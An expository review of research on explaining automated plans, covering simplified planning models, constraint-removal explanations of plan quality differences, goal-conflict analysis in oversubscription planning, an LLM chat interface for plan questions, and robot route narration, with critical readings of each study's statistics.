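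Dropping facts had a smaller effect on time, which was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.029) but would not be after a standard correction for the five comparisons. Treating chance outcomes as certain had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.096). In the group that saw the probabilities, 88% said they understood them, so this simplification might help more among people who do not.

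### Were people more accurate, or more satisfied?

Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a "pretty drastic reduction" in correct answers, from 22 people with all four simplifications to 18 with the full model. But they kept 27 of the 30 people in the simplified group and only 21 of the 30 in the full-model group. Among the people they kept, 81% were correct with the simplifications and 86% with the full model. Among all 30 people in each group, the figures are 73% and 60%.

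The fairer comparison depends on why nine people dropped out of one group and three out of the other, and the paper does not report the reasons separately. Excluding them hides a drawback of the full model if the longer text made them run out of time, but if they failed to read the instructions, their results reveal little about the explanation. Even the comparison that favors simplification rests on a difference of four people, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that simplification made people faster is much stronger than the evidence that it made them more accurate.

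Satisfaction was highest in the slowest group. The researchers suggest that the long explanation impressed people even though it slowed them down and may have misled them. However, 19 of 21 people were satisfied with the full model and 23 of 27 with all four simplifications, so the difference could also be due to chance. Longer texts also did not consistently satisfy more people, since the second-longest version satisfied only 67%. The results still support the researchers' more general point that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

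### When a true answer misleads about another question

An explanation can answer one question correctly and still mislead the user about others. In the full travel model, each 50-minute ride on the express train has a one-half chance of getting the traveler downtown, so getting there takes 100 minutes on average. The simplified model assumes that the first ride always succeeds. This is enough to show that the trip from home to the terminal cannot take an hour, because it takes 105 minutes even with perfect luck. But a traveler who used the simplified times to decide when to leave home could easily miss the flight.

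Sreedharan and colleagues recognize that a very simple model could lose its connection to the real problem and amount to a lie. Their main safeguard is universal soundness, which ensures that the simplified model never makes the system look less capable than it is, so the explanation will not discourage users from asking for something possible. They also argue that it protects users from placing unwarranted trust in the system, but this is doubtful because a sound simplification can make the system look more capable than it is. For example, the user might buy a whisk and then discover that mixing still fails a quarter of the time.

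They also require the system to tell users that the model is simplified and, where possible, how it differs from the full model. In the cake example, the robot could add that it has ignored arm movements and the chance that mixing fails. The user would then know that the whisk may not be the only obstacle. The study did not test whether such a warning changes what people expect.

Naming only the first unreachable subgoal can mislead in a similar way. If the operator of Sarwar and Ray's rover charged the battery just enough to reach cell 13, the rover still could not collect the rock sample in cell 14. The operator would have to ask again, perhaps several times, before learning how much charge the whole trip requires.

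## Finding why an alternative plan is worse by removing constraints

Naming an unreachable subgoal helps only if the task is impossible. Often the user's alternative would work but take longer. Suppose a dispatcher asks why a planner chose one delivery truck rather than another. The planner can add a requirement to use the other truck and compute the best plan that satisfies it, as Krarup and colleagues proposed in 2021. If the new plan takes a longer route, the dispatcher learns how the plans differ, but not why the other truck can't take the shorter route.

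Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, look for the reason by removing parts of the problem. They remove a constraint, such as a weight limit on a bridge, and compute both plans again. If the two plans now cost the same, the constraint explains the difference. The program can remove four kinds of constraint:

- a state fact, which disappears from the whole planning model
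- a precondition, while the fact itself stays in the model
- the duration of an action, so that the action can take any amount of time
- the timing of an outside event, such as food spoiling at a set minute

Removing a constraint produces an abstraction, because every plan that worked before still works. Sreedharan and colleagues also leave facts out of a planning model, but to represent what the user doesn't know, and their explanations put the missing facts back. Krarup and colleagues make no assumptions about the user's knowledge. They leave out a constraint to test whether it matters. This can help a dispatcher who knows every rule of the delivery problem but cannot tell which one makes the other truck slower. However, the test cannot show which reasons the dispatcher has already considered.

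### Three trucks and a bridge

A delivery task from the user study in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method. A driver has to take meat from a depot to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. Driving takes 10 minutes between the depot and the grocer, 15 minutes between the grocer and the butcher, and 20 minutes between the depot and the butcher. The road from the depot to the butcher crosses a bridge that only small trucks may use. Meat spoils if it spends more than 21 minutes without refrigeration.

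The best plan uses a small refrigerated truck and visits the grocer first, which takes 10 + 15 = 25 minutes of driving. In a small unrefrigerated truck, the meat would spoil on this route, so the driver has to cross the bridge to the butcher first and then go to the grocer, which takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. A large unrefrigerated truck cannot cross the bridge, and it cannot reach the butcher through the grocer before the meat spoils, so no plan works.

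The effect of each removal follows from these times. The table leaves out the few minutes for boarding, loading and unloading.

| Constraint removed | Best plan with any truck | Best plan with the small unrefrigerated truck | Best plan with the large truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 minutes | 35 minutes | None works |
| Spoilage limit | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Bridge weight limit | 25 minutes | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
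| Driving times | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |

Without the spoilage limit, the small unrefrigerated truck can visit the grocer first and finish as quickly as the refrigerated one. The spoilage limit therefore fully explains the small truck's longer route. Removing the bridge limit makes no difference to the small truck, because it could already cross the bridge.

### Convergence and perturbation

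Removing the driving times also makes the plans equal, but only by making every route take no time at all. To separate such removals from more useful ones, Krarup and colleagues measure two things. Let *p* be the cost of the planner's plan and *q* the cost of the best plan that meets the user's requirement. Let *p*′ and *q*′ be the costs of the best plans for the same two problems after the removal. Then

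degree of convergence = 1 − |*p*′ − *q*′| / |*p* − *q*|

degree of perturbation = |*p* − *p*′| / *p*

Convergence is the share of the original difference that disappears. Perturbation is the relative change in the cost of the planner's own plan. The delivery task includes an example of each of the four cases that Krarup and colleagues distinguish.

| Case | Convergence | Perturbation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
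| Fully convergent and non-perturbing | 1 | 0 | Spoilage limit, small unrefrigerated truck |
| Fully convergent and perturbing | 1 | Above 0 | Driving times, small unrefrigerated truck |
| Partially convergent | Between 0 and 1 | 0 or more | Bridge limit, large truck |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 or more | Bridge limit, small unrefrigerated truck |

Krarup and colleagues prefer fully convergent, non-perturbing removals, because these account for the whole difference and leave the cost of the original plan alone.

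For the large truck, *q* does not exist, so they replace |*p* − *q*| with *p* + γ, where γ is larger than the cost of any plan. Removing the bridge limit gives a convergence of 1 − 10/(25 + γ), which is 0.92 if γ is 100 and 0.99 if γ is 1,000. The exact value therefore means little when the user's alternative is impossible. The removal still counts as partial, because the large truck would take 35 minutes rather than 25.

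But "partial" refers to the difference in cost, and the question in the study was why the problem becomes unsolvable with the large truck. The bridge limit answers that question well, since without it the truck could deliver the meat in time. Removing the spoilage limit would also solve the problem, and it would make the large truck as fast as the others. A dispatcher who only wants to know why the large truck can't do the job doesn't need that second result.

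The preference for non-perturbing removals also suits questions about alternatives that might have been just as good, like the dispatcher's truck, better than questions about shortcuts. The receptionist in the parcel example proposed riding up without recharging, which would cost 8 instead of 18. Removing the battery requirement makes this shortcut work, but it also lowers the cost of the planner's own best plan to 8, so convergence is 1 and perturbation is 10/18, or about 0.56. The low battery is still the right explanation. No other removal can make the shortcut work with less perturbation, because once a plan that costs 8 is valid, the planner can use it too.

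### Too many constraints pass the test

The 2024 paper uses a slightly different delivery problem, with one ordinary truck, one refrigerated truck and a spoilage limit of 22 minutes. The program tested 585 combinations of constraint removals, and 489 of them brought the two plans within two minutes of each other. Eight of these tied as the best explanation because they removed the fewest constraints and changed the original plan's cost the least.

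The first of the eight explanations the program found removes the fact that goods are in a truck. In the resulting model, the refrigerated truck can stay at the depot and keep the meat fresh while the other truck delivers it. The costs match exactly, but a dispatcher would learn nothing from this explanation. Another explanation removes the time at which the meat spoils.

Several sensible explanations can also pass the test equally well. Krarup and colleagues show that the unrefrigerated truck becomes as fast as the other one if the model ignores refrigeration, if the butcher no longer needs the meat to be fresh, or if the meat does not spoil after 22 minutes. Each removal gives a different explanation of the same problem, and only the last mentions a number. The test does not determine which explanation a user would find most natural.

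### How people explained the difference

To find out which reasons people give, Krarup and colleagues recruited 20 people online for the 2026 study. Each participant read about four planning tasks: the deliveries, a satellite taking images, a building project, and a rover collecting samples. For each task, they saw the best plan, two requirements that would make it worse or impossible, and the worse plan if there was one. They explained in writing why each requirement had that effect, which produced 160 explanations.

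The researchers identified the reasons in each explanation, removed the corresponding constraints from the planning model, and computed the effect. They matched 151 explanations (94%) to at least one abstraction. This is weaker evidence that people "use abstractions" than it appears, because participants only had to mention a feature of the task that the researchers could remove, not imagine the task without it. Explanations also counted if they only described the difference or cited irrelevant constraints.

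The 160 explanations contained 265 abstractions in total, with these effects:

| Effect of the removal | Number |
|---|---|
| Fully convergent and non-perturbing | 127 |
| Fully convergent and perturbing | 32 |
| Partially convergent | 58 |
| Irrelevant | 48 |

Of the 265 abstractions, 60% were fully convergent, and about 80% of those were non-perturbing. The 60% figure is consistent throughout the paper, but the detailed list of abstractions has 144 non-perturbing and 15 perturbing ones, which would make the non-perturbing share 91% rather than 80%. The list also counts 37 mentions of the time needed for driving, navigating, turning or gathering resources as non-perturbing. If removing a duration lets an action take no time, as in the 2024 method, these removals should speed up the original plan too. Counting them as perturbing would lower the share to 67%.

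Krarup and colleagues also expected people to give a single cause, but the results did not support this. Of the 151 explanations with an abstraction, 71 contained one cause, 43 contained two, and 37 contained three or more. The share with a single cause did not differ significantly from half (p = 0.26).

The other main results were significant at the 0.01 level, but the tests treated all the explanations or abstractions as independent, even though each participant wrote eight explanations. The study had only 20 participants and four tasks, so the exact percentages may not hold for other problems.

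### Causal explanations can still be wrong

The researchers classed 123 of the explanations as causal and 37 as descriptive. A causal explanation gives a reason for the difference, whether or not that reason is correct, while a descriptive one only identifies what differs, such as "more steps are involved".

Of the 48 irrelevant abstractions, 27 came from one question about the satellite. Participants had to explain why a plan takes longer if the satellite uses a particular instrument for one of its infrared images. That instrument cannot take visible-light images, so the satellite needs a second instrument. Many participants blamed the time needed to turn on, calibrate and turn off the extra instrument. But the satellite can do these things during other actions, so removing the time they take does not reduce the difference in duration between the plans. One of the paper's examples of a causal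 explanation also ends with this mistake.

A system that simply imitated these explanations would repeat such errors. Testing each reason against the planning model would catch them, so it is safer to compute the possible causes first and use evidence about people only to choose among them.

### Searching for a cause

*Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, a companion paper by Krarup, Coles and colleagues from the same conference, does roughly this. The 2024 program tried single removals, then pairs, and so on, with no particular order among combinations of the same size. It had to solve two planning problems for every combination, and it took almost three hours to find that both missing abilities mattered for a rover that could sample neither soil nor rock. Krarup and colleagues point out that such a wait might be acceptable for ground teams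 that spend hours planning one day of a rover's work, but not for a conversation.

The companion paper adds several rules for skipping combinations:

- The order of removals doesn't matter, so the program tests each combination only once.
- Removing a constraint can never make the best plan worse. Once the user's alternative costs no more than the original plan did, further removals can only increase perturbation, so the program stops there.
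- If a set of removals already makes the plans equal, the program skips every larger set that contains it.
- The program keeps only removals that add no new actions to the original plan. It could remove a truck's safety check, for example, because the rest of the plan would stay the same.

The rule about larger sets favors short explanations. The companion paper reports that people tend to use fewer abstractions, but the study does not establish this. The rule is also justified because a larger set can never perturb the original plan less than a smaller set it contains.

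The stopping rule lets the program do some unnecessary work. Perturbation can be above zero even when the user's alternative still costs more than the original plan did, although Krarup and colleagues state otherwise. For example, removing the minute needed to load a truck would shorten both delivery plans, but the unrefrigerated truck would still be slower. The program would keep adding removals to this one, even though every resulting combination would also be perturbing. The printed pseudocode also continues from a different group of removals than the text describes, so anyone rebuilding the program should follow the text.

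The companion paper also tests three heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing which removal to try next. One favors removals that bring the two plans' costs closer together. Another favors removals that change the original plan's cost as little as possible. The third, the plan-distance heuristic, counts the actions that appear in either the original plan or its new version but not both, and favors removals with the smallest count.

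| Search method | Average time to a fully convergent removal | Average time to one that is also non-perturbing |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, without a heuristic | 323 seconds | 429 seconds |
| Smallest gap between the plans | 232 seconds | 339 seconds |
| Smallest change in the original plan's cost | 252 seconds | 356 seconds |
| Plan distance | 218 seconds | 327 seconds |

The plan-distance heuristic saved about a third of the time, but a user would still wait more than three and a half minutes. Solving the planning problems takes most of that time, which limits how much time a better search order can save. The breadth-first search also used the new skipping rules, so the comparison does not show how much those rules helped.

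The test problems came from planning competitions, and the researchers used random requirements in place of questions from real users. Many of these requirements made the problem impossible to solve, and explaining them meant removing several constraints, so the times may differ for ordinary questions.

The researchers call the resulting explanations "human-aligned" but did not compare them with those participants wrote. Neither 2026 paper tested whether such explanations help people understand a plan better. The participants in the study only wrote explanations, and the companion paper measured only the search. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that people may not find the computed explanations satisfactory and plan to test this.

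### Showing the whole conflict

An explanation that names only the removed constraint can leave the user to work out how that constraint causes the problem. "The meat spoils after 21 minutes" explains the small unrefrigerated truck's route only to someone who also knows how long each road takes. A method from mathematical optimization includes the other constraints. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) adds the user's question to the problem as extra constraints. It then computes an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were removed, and shows the set to the user as a graph of connected reasons.

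*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) also requires the alternative to be as good as the best solution, so a workable but worse alternative produces a conflict too. In the delivery task, the conflict would include the small unrefrigerated truck, the spoilage limit, the driving times and a requirement to finish within 25 minutes of driving. This is closer to a complete argument, but it can be long; one example in the paper contains eight constraints in addition to the user's question. The same question can also have several irreducible conflicts of different sizes, so the explanation's length depends on which one the program finds.

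### From a cause to a change

The dispatcher cannot stop meat from spoiling, so the constraint that explains the delay may not help avoid it. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) presents a method that looks for changes someone could make. The user describes a property the plan should have, and the method finds the smallest plausible change to the problem that makes such a plan possible. In the paper's version of the delivery task, the truck is at the depot, the driver is at a coffee shop, and there is no way to walk between them. The smallest change is to have the driver start at the depot.

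The method can also look for a change that gives every valid plan the desired property. For example, if the truck must always return to the depot after its deliveries, the user can add this to the goal. Gigante and colleagues prove that for most kinds of change they study, finding one is in the same complexity class as planning itself, but they have not yet developed practical algorithms.

A dispatcher who wants to use the large truck might have to choose between strengthening the bridge, which would allow a 35-minute plan, and refrigerating the truck, which would allow a 25-minute one. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys methods that change a planning problem and finds that most cannot compare the benefits of different kinds of change.

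## Explaining which goals cannot be achieved together

The dispatcher in the delivery task had only two deliveries to arrange. On a busier day, there may be more requests than the fuel or working hours allow, so the dispatcher has to leave some out. Planning under these conditions is called oversubscription planning. The planner gets a budget, such as an amount of fuel, and a set of hard and soft goals. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves every hard goal within the budget. Soft goals are optional, and a plan may achieve none of them.

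If the dispatcher could put a number on the value of each soft goal, the planner could compute the most valuable plan. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) assume that people often find it too difficult to assign these values and instead look at a proposed plan, object to it and change what they ask for. To do this well, people need to know which goals conflict.

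### From one plan to every plan

Suppose a van has 10 liters of fuel for four deliveries, each a separate round trip from the depot. The hospital takes 6 liters, the school 4, the bakery 3 and the farm 7. All four deliveries are soft goals. The planner produces a plan that serves the bakery and the farm, and the dispatcher asks why it leaves out the hospital.

Eifler and colleagues answer the question by finding what all plans that include the hospital have in common. None of them includes the farm, so the answer is that serving the hospital means giving up the farm. They point out that comparing the original plan with a single new plan that includes the hospital can mislead, because two plans may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the question. If the new plan serves the hospital and the school, the dispatcher would seem to have to give up both the farm and the bakery to serve the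 hospital, but the van could serve the hospital and the bakery on 9 liters.

This answer consists of plan properties rather than steps. Plan properties are features that a plan may or may not have, such as "the farm gets its delivery", "the van avoids the ring road" or "the school comes before the bakery". Eifler and colleagues describe such properties as an abstraction level for explaining the set of possible plans. The description of that set becomes finer as the list of properties gets longer or more specific. Unlike dropping facts from the planning model, choosing different properties does not change which plans work, because the planner still uses every detail of the model to work out which properties can occur together.

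Let Π be the set of all plans within the budget. One property entails another if every plan in Π that has the first also has the second. A set of properties *X* excludes a set *Y* if no plan in Π has all the properties in both sets, which Eifler and colleagues write as

Π ⊨ ⋀*X* ⇒ ¬⋀*Y*.

These plan-property dependencies hold only for a particular budget. With 13 liters of fuel, the van could serve both the hospital and the farm.

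### Minimal conflicts and how to use them

*X* excludes *Y* exactly when no plan achieves everything in *X* and *Y* together. The program therefore only has to find the minimal unsolvable goal sets. These are sets of soft goals that no plan achieves in full, although for each smaller selection from the set there is a plan that does. The van has three of these conflicts:

- hospital and farm, which would take 13 liters
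- school and farm, which would take 11 liters
- hospital, school and bakery, which would take 13 liters

One tank is also not enough for the hospital, the school and the farm together, but this set of goals is not minimal because it contains two smaller conflicts.

The dispatcher initially cares most about the farm and accepts the plan that serves the bakery and the farm. The dispatcher then asks about the hospital and then the school, and learns each time that adding it would mean dropping the farm. Since the farm delivery blocks two others, the dispatcher postpones it and asks for the hospital, the school and the bakery. No plan achieves all three, because of the third conflict. Any two can be served together, and the dispatcher chooses the hospital and the school.

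A plan may also omit a goal that could have been achieved along with the others, because in this process the planner only tries to achieve the goals the user requires. If the dispatcher required only the hospital delivery and the planner planned only that delivery, the answer to "why not the school?" would be that the van can serve the school as well.

### The cost of finding every conflict

The simplest search starts with all the soft goals and runs a planner to test whether they can all be achieved together. If they can't, it tests each set made by removing one goal, and repeats this for every set that fails. A set is a minimal conflict if it fails but removing any one goal from it gives a set that succeeds. For the van, this takes 14 of the 16 possible tests. The search can also start with no goals and add them one by one, which works better when even small sets tend to fail. The number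 of possible sets doubles with each additional goal, so 20 goals give more than a million.

In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues find conflicts between goals without running a planner for every set of goals. One of their methods explores the reachable states in a single search and records which combinations of goals it has achieved. They tested it on 1,517 problems adapted from planning competitions, limiting the cost of a plan to three quarters of the lowest known cost of achieving all the goals. The method found every conflict within 30 minutes in 745 problems, 165 more than the best earlier method. They also add properties about order and timing, such as delivering one package before another. On fairly large problems, the analysis remained reasonably effective for up to four or five such properties, and sometimes for more.

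Answering a single question takes less work than finding every conflict. The program can treat the goals in the question as hard goals and look for conflicts among the rest.

Even when a computer can find all the conflicts, there may be too many for a person to read. Many of the competition problems had only a handful, but one had 3,060. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) suggests showing only the conflicts that involve a goal the user has just added, since these reveal the consequences of that decision.

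A summary can sometimes replace the list of conflicts. In a version of the card game FreeCell with a limited budget, the goals are to finish each of the four suits, but no three suits can be finished together. A player who asks why the plan doesn't finish clubs and spades is told that this would rule out finishing hearts or diamonds. Eifler and colleagues note that it would be shorter and more informative to say that only two suits can be finished, since the same limit applies to every pair. They left detecting such patterns automatically to future research.

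*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) describes an alternative in which the planner returns every plan whose soft goals are not a subset of another plan's. For the van, these plans would serve the hospital and the school, the hospital and the bakery, the school and the bakery, or the bakery and the farm. The dispatcher could choose directly from these plans, but would have to work out from them that the farm is the main obstacle.

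### Testing the explanations on three tasks

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) tested whether knowing which goals conflict helps people find better compromises. They used three tasks, with results from 100 people on each. Only half the people could ask why a plan lacked a property or why there was no plan. An earlier workshop paper, *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, reports a smaller version of the study with 40 people per task.

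| Task | Source of conflicts | Properties | Minimal conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport: deliver packages with two trucks | Fuel | 15 | 37 |
| Parent's Afternoon: drive family members to activities and run errands | Opening and pick-up times | 13 | 25 |
| Rovers: collect data on Mars and send it to a relay | Resources and upload times | 14 | 102 |

The properties in Parent's Afternoon included getting a child to soccer training, shopping before sports, and never having Grandma and a friend in the car together. Each property was worth a fixed number of points. Participants repeatedly chose which properties to require, received a plan if one existed, and tried to raise their total. Neither the planner nor the explanations used the points, so participants had to find the best compromise themselves. They received £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50, depending on their best plan. In the workshop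 version, the bonus was £1.50 for 60% of the maximum points, £2.00 for 80% and £2.50 for 100%.

In Parent's Afternoon, people with explanations had significantly better plans throughout the 30 minutes (p = 0.01 after 9, 18 and 30 minutes). In Transport, the two groups progressed at a similar rate at first, but the group with explanations was significantly ahead from the 15th minute. In Rovers, the groups did not differ significantly, and by the end the group without explanations had almost caught up (p = 0.88).

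Eifler and colleagues attribute the Rovers result partly to inexperience with a difficult task. They had invited people from the earlier tasks to return and use the same version of the tool as before. Among participants who had explanations, those returning did better on Rovers than new ones, and the difference in medians was significant after 30 minutes (p = 0.02). Experience with the tool may be the reason, but people who choose to come back may also be more motivated or better at such puzzles. Among returning participants alone, the advantage of explanations looked larger than in the full group but was still not significant (p = 0.40 after 30 minutes).

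The results may also overstate the benefit of explanations. The researchers excluded people in the explanation group who never asked a question, which removed about a quarter of its first-time users. The other group could not ask questions, so its less engaged members could remain. If people who ignored the explanations were also less interested in the task, excluding them would have raised the group's average even if the explanations were useless.

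Participants rated the explanations 6 out of 7 for helpfulness on average, but some found them hard to interpret. In the workshop version, three people were unsure whether choosing one property in a conflict ruled out just one of the others or all of them. Eifler and colleagues answer that it rules out all of them, which is easy to misread. In the conflict between hospital, school and bakery, choosing the hospital means the van cannot serve both of the others, but it can still serve either one.

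In the 2022 study, participants who received no explanations described in free text what explanations they would have liked. In 16% of the answers, they asked for information about conflicts between properties. Another 14% of the answers were about the planning model, such as whether a guitar can stay behind at the music lesson. A list of conflicts does not answer that kind of question, but model reconciliation could supply the missing fact.

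### How far a limit would have to move

One participant in the workshop version wanted to know why so many goals were incompatible with taking Grandma shopping. Listing the goals that conflict does not show what they compete for. In *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022) explain a conflict by the smallest change to a limit that would remove it. Krarup and colleagues remove a constraint entirely to see whether it matters, while Eifler and colleagues' method also shows the user how much more fuel or time would be enough.

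The method starts with a set of relaxed problems, such as the same problem with one, two or three more units of fuel. These are abstractions of the original, as are problems with a constraint removed. A relaxed problem explains a conflict if the conflict is absent from it but present in every less relaxed problem in the set.

In the paper's example, a rover can upload data only between times 4 and 6, and it cannot deliver both of two particular samples. The explanation is that delivering both would require the upload window to open three time units earlier or close one unit later. The method gives both changes because neither is a smaller version of the other. A mission planner may be able to arrange only one.

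For the van, one more liter of fuel would remove the conflict between the school and the farm, and three more would remove either of the other conflicts. However, removing one conflict can expose a larger one. The school, the bakery and the farm together need 14 liters. With 10 liters, this set is not a minimal conflict because the school and the farm already conflict. With 11 liters, the van can serve both of them, so the set of three becomes a minimal conflict. A dispatcher who planned to serve the bakery and the farm, and added one liter to serve the school along with the farm, would have to drop the bakery.

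Computing these explanations requires finding the conflicts in many relaxed problems. Eifler and colleagues tested two methods of avoiding repeated work against a baseline that analyzed each relaxed problem separately. Reusing the goal combinations already known to be achievable worked better on problems with limited resources, solving 81 of 160 within two hours, compared with 61 for the baseline. Continuing a single search as the limits loosened worked better on problems with time windows, solving 293 of 408, compared with 205 for the baseline. The paper includes no user study, and someone still has to decide which limits the program should consider changing.

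### Asking about conflicts in a chat

The tool in the 2022 study offered fixed questions. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* adds a chat interface. A language model translates the user's question into one of six types, a separate program computes the answer, and the language model puts it into words. The researchers collected the question types by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company.

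The questions "why not?" and "how?" can require different answers. Suppose a delivery van's plan serves the hospital and the school, and the dispatcher asks why it leaves out the farm. The program finds that the farm conflicts with the hospital and, separately, with the school. If the dispatcher instead asks how to serve the farm, the program looks for a minimal correction set, a smallest selection of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, and answers that both the hospital and the school must be given up. A dispatcher who saw only the two conflicts could easily conclude that dropping either delivery would be enough.

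In a study of 131 people, the researchers compared the chat interface to fixed questions and template answers. Participants had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets. They saw only which goals were achievable, not the plans themselves. The best selection left out a drink with friends, although it was worth 3 points, the most any activity was worth. Starting with the most valuable goals, a common strategy in the 2022 study, could therefore lead people away from the best solution.

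| Result | Chat (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but people who used the chat rated it significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. They needed fewer questions partly because one message, such as "Can I enforce any other goals?", could trigger many queries at once. In the chat group, people who asked more questions also tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but there was no such relationship in the template group. This could mean that the conversations helped, or that more committed participants both asked more and scored higher.

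The language model correctly identified both the type and the goals in 91 of 100 sampled questions. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The researchers did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were correct. In a problem with 224 conflicts, the language model has to select which ones to mention, and an omission could mislead the user even if the program had computed every conflict correctly.

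### When nobody listed the important property

All these explanations depend on a list of properties that someone chose. In the user studies, the researchers wrote the list. Eifler and colleagues recognize that choosing these properties is a new problem, and in their later work on faster algorithms, they leave automatically identifying the relevant ones to future research.

An incomplete list of properties does not produce false conflicts, because adding a property never makes an unachievable combination achievable, but it can make a combination look acceptable when it is not. Suppose the van's driver has to return with at least one liter in the tank, but nobody has listed this as a property. The three conflicts that the program found are still correct, but its results will also show the dispatcher that the van can serve the hospital and the school, which would leave the tank empty. Adding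 this one-liter reserve to the list produces two new conflicts, because the van cannot keep the reserve if it serves both the hospital and the school, or both the bakery and the farm.

People often discover what they care about only when they see a plan that lacks it. The tool in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* lets users address new issues that arise during planning, but its simplified version for lay users has a fixed set of properties. The chat system can turn a sentence such as "never bring kids shopping" into a formal property. If it mistranslates the sentence, the program will find conflicts for a property the user did not ask about, so the researchers suggest translating the formal property back into plain words for the user to check.

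The researchers switched this feature off in their study so that everyone would solve the same problem. Fixing the goals also let them compute all the conflicts beforehand, so participants didn't have to wait for this during the conversation. If a dispatcher mentioned the fuel reserve halfway through planning, the program would have to find the new conflicts then.

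## Narrating what a robot did at a chosen level of detail

People who meet a robot at the end of a trip may want to know what it did on the way before they ask why. By 2015, four service robots at Carnegie Mellon University, called CoBots, had driven more than 1,000 kilometers through office buildings to carry objects and escort visitors. Their developers had to search log files to find out what had happened on these trips. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) proposed that the robot turn its recorded experience into language, which they call verbalization by analogy with visualization.

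### Three dimensions of a narration

A researcher debugging the robot may want a description of every stretch of the route, while someone who walked beside it may only want to know the distance. Rosenthal and colleagues arrange the possible narrations of one trip in a verbalization space with three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it sets | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | Level 1: map coordinates. Level 2: angles, distances and times. Level 3: left turns, right turns and straight stretches. Level 4: rooms, corridors and other landmarks |
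| Specificity | How much the robot reports | General picture: the route as a whole. Summary: one statement per floor. Detailed narrative: every stretch of the route |
| Locality | The part of the route | The whole route, a region such as one floor, or the surroundings of one landmark |

"Abstraction" here refers to the choice of words, not to a planning model with facts left out.

The settings give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Rosenthal and colleagues call the dimensions orthogonal, but they are not fully independent. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017) lists what the robot reports for each combination. In a general picture, Levels 2 and 3 both give the total distance and time, so switching between them changes nothing. At Level 4, the robot names landmarks and leaves out distances and times. So a visitor who asks for room names instead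 of distances in meters would also not hear how long the trip took.

### From a route to sentences

The robot's map consists of points, each with coordinates, a floor and a building, and of straight connections between points, each with a distance and a travel time. The developers labeled points by hand with room numbers, room types and corridor names. Given a route and a position in the verbalization space, the algorithm takes six steps:

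1. It chooses the vocabulary for the abstraction level.
2. It labels the route with facts in that vocabulary, such as landmarks or distances.
3. It cuts the route down to the part that the locality setting specifies.
4. It divides this part into segments according to the specificity setting.
5. It fills in a sentence template for each segment, such as "I went through the [corridor]".
6. It joins the sentences.

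In the paper's example, CoBot travels from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. A researcher chooses Level 4, the whole route, and a detailed narrative. The algorithm merges neighboring points that have the same label, which leaves seven segments: the first office, the 3200 corridor, the elevator, a bridge, a kitchen, the 7400 corridor, and the second office. The narration begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues like this to the destination.

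A person who accompanied the robot chooses Level 2, the seventh floor, and a general picture. The algorithm now discards the third floor, treats the rest as a single segment, and produces "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

These two narrations differ in all three dimensions. Changing one setting of the researcher's narration at a time shows what each dimension does.

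| Change to the researcher's settings | What the robot reports |
|---|---|
| None | All seven places, in order |
| Specificity: general picture | Office 3201 and office 7416 |
| Locality: seventh floor | The route from the seventh-floor elevator, past the bridge, kitchen and corridor, to office 7416 |
| Abstraction: Level 3 | Each left or right turn and the distance between turns |

Rosenthal and colleagues ran the algorithm with all 36 settings on 24 randomly generated routes. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, compared with 14 to 21 for summaries and 10 to 18 for general pictures. Summaries were hardly longer than general pictures because the two are identical for single-floor routes, which made up half the sample. The test shows that the settings change the text, but no readers took part.

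Word counts also do not measure how much a reader learns. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which people guess which of three goals a warehouse robot is pursuing. They read one action from its plan, then two, then three, in one of several orders. The number of actions at each stage is the same for every order, so comparing the guesses can show which actions are worth mentioning first.

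The 2016 test used planned routes, not completed trips. Rosenthal and colleagues use one algorithm for both and do not distinguish between past and future tense, since narrating a planned route is equivalent to giving driving directions. But to report a completed trip, the algorithm needs the recorded route. If it were given the plan instead, the robot would report going through any corridor it had planned to use but avoided.

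### Learning what "tell me more" means

Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, trained a program to map ordinary requests to the verbalization space, since few users would think to ask for "Level 4, global environment, detailed narrative". They asked 100 people online to imagine that a robot had just arrived at their office. Each person completed twelve rounds of writing a request for a certain kind of account, seeing an example of one, and writing a second request to change it. This produced 2,400 sentences.

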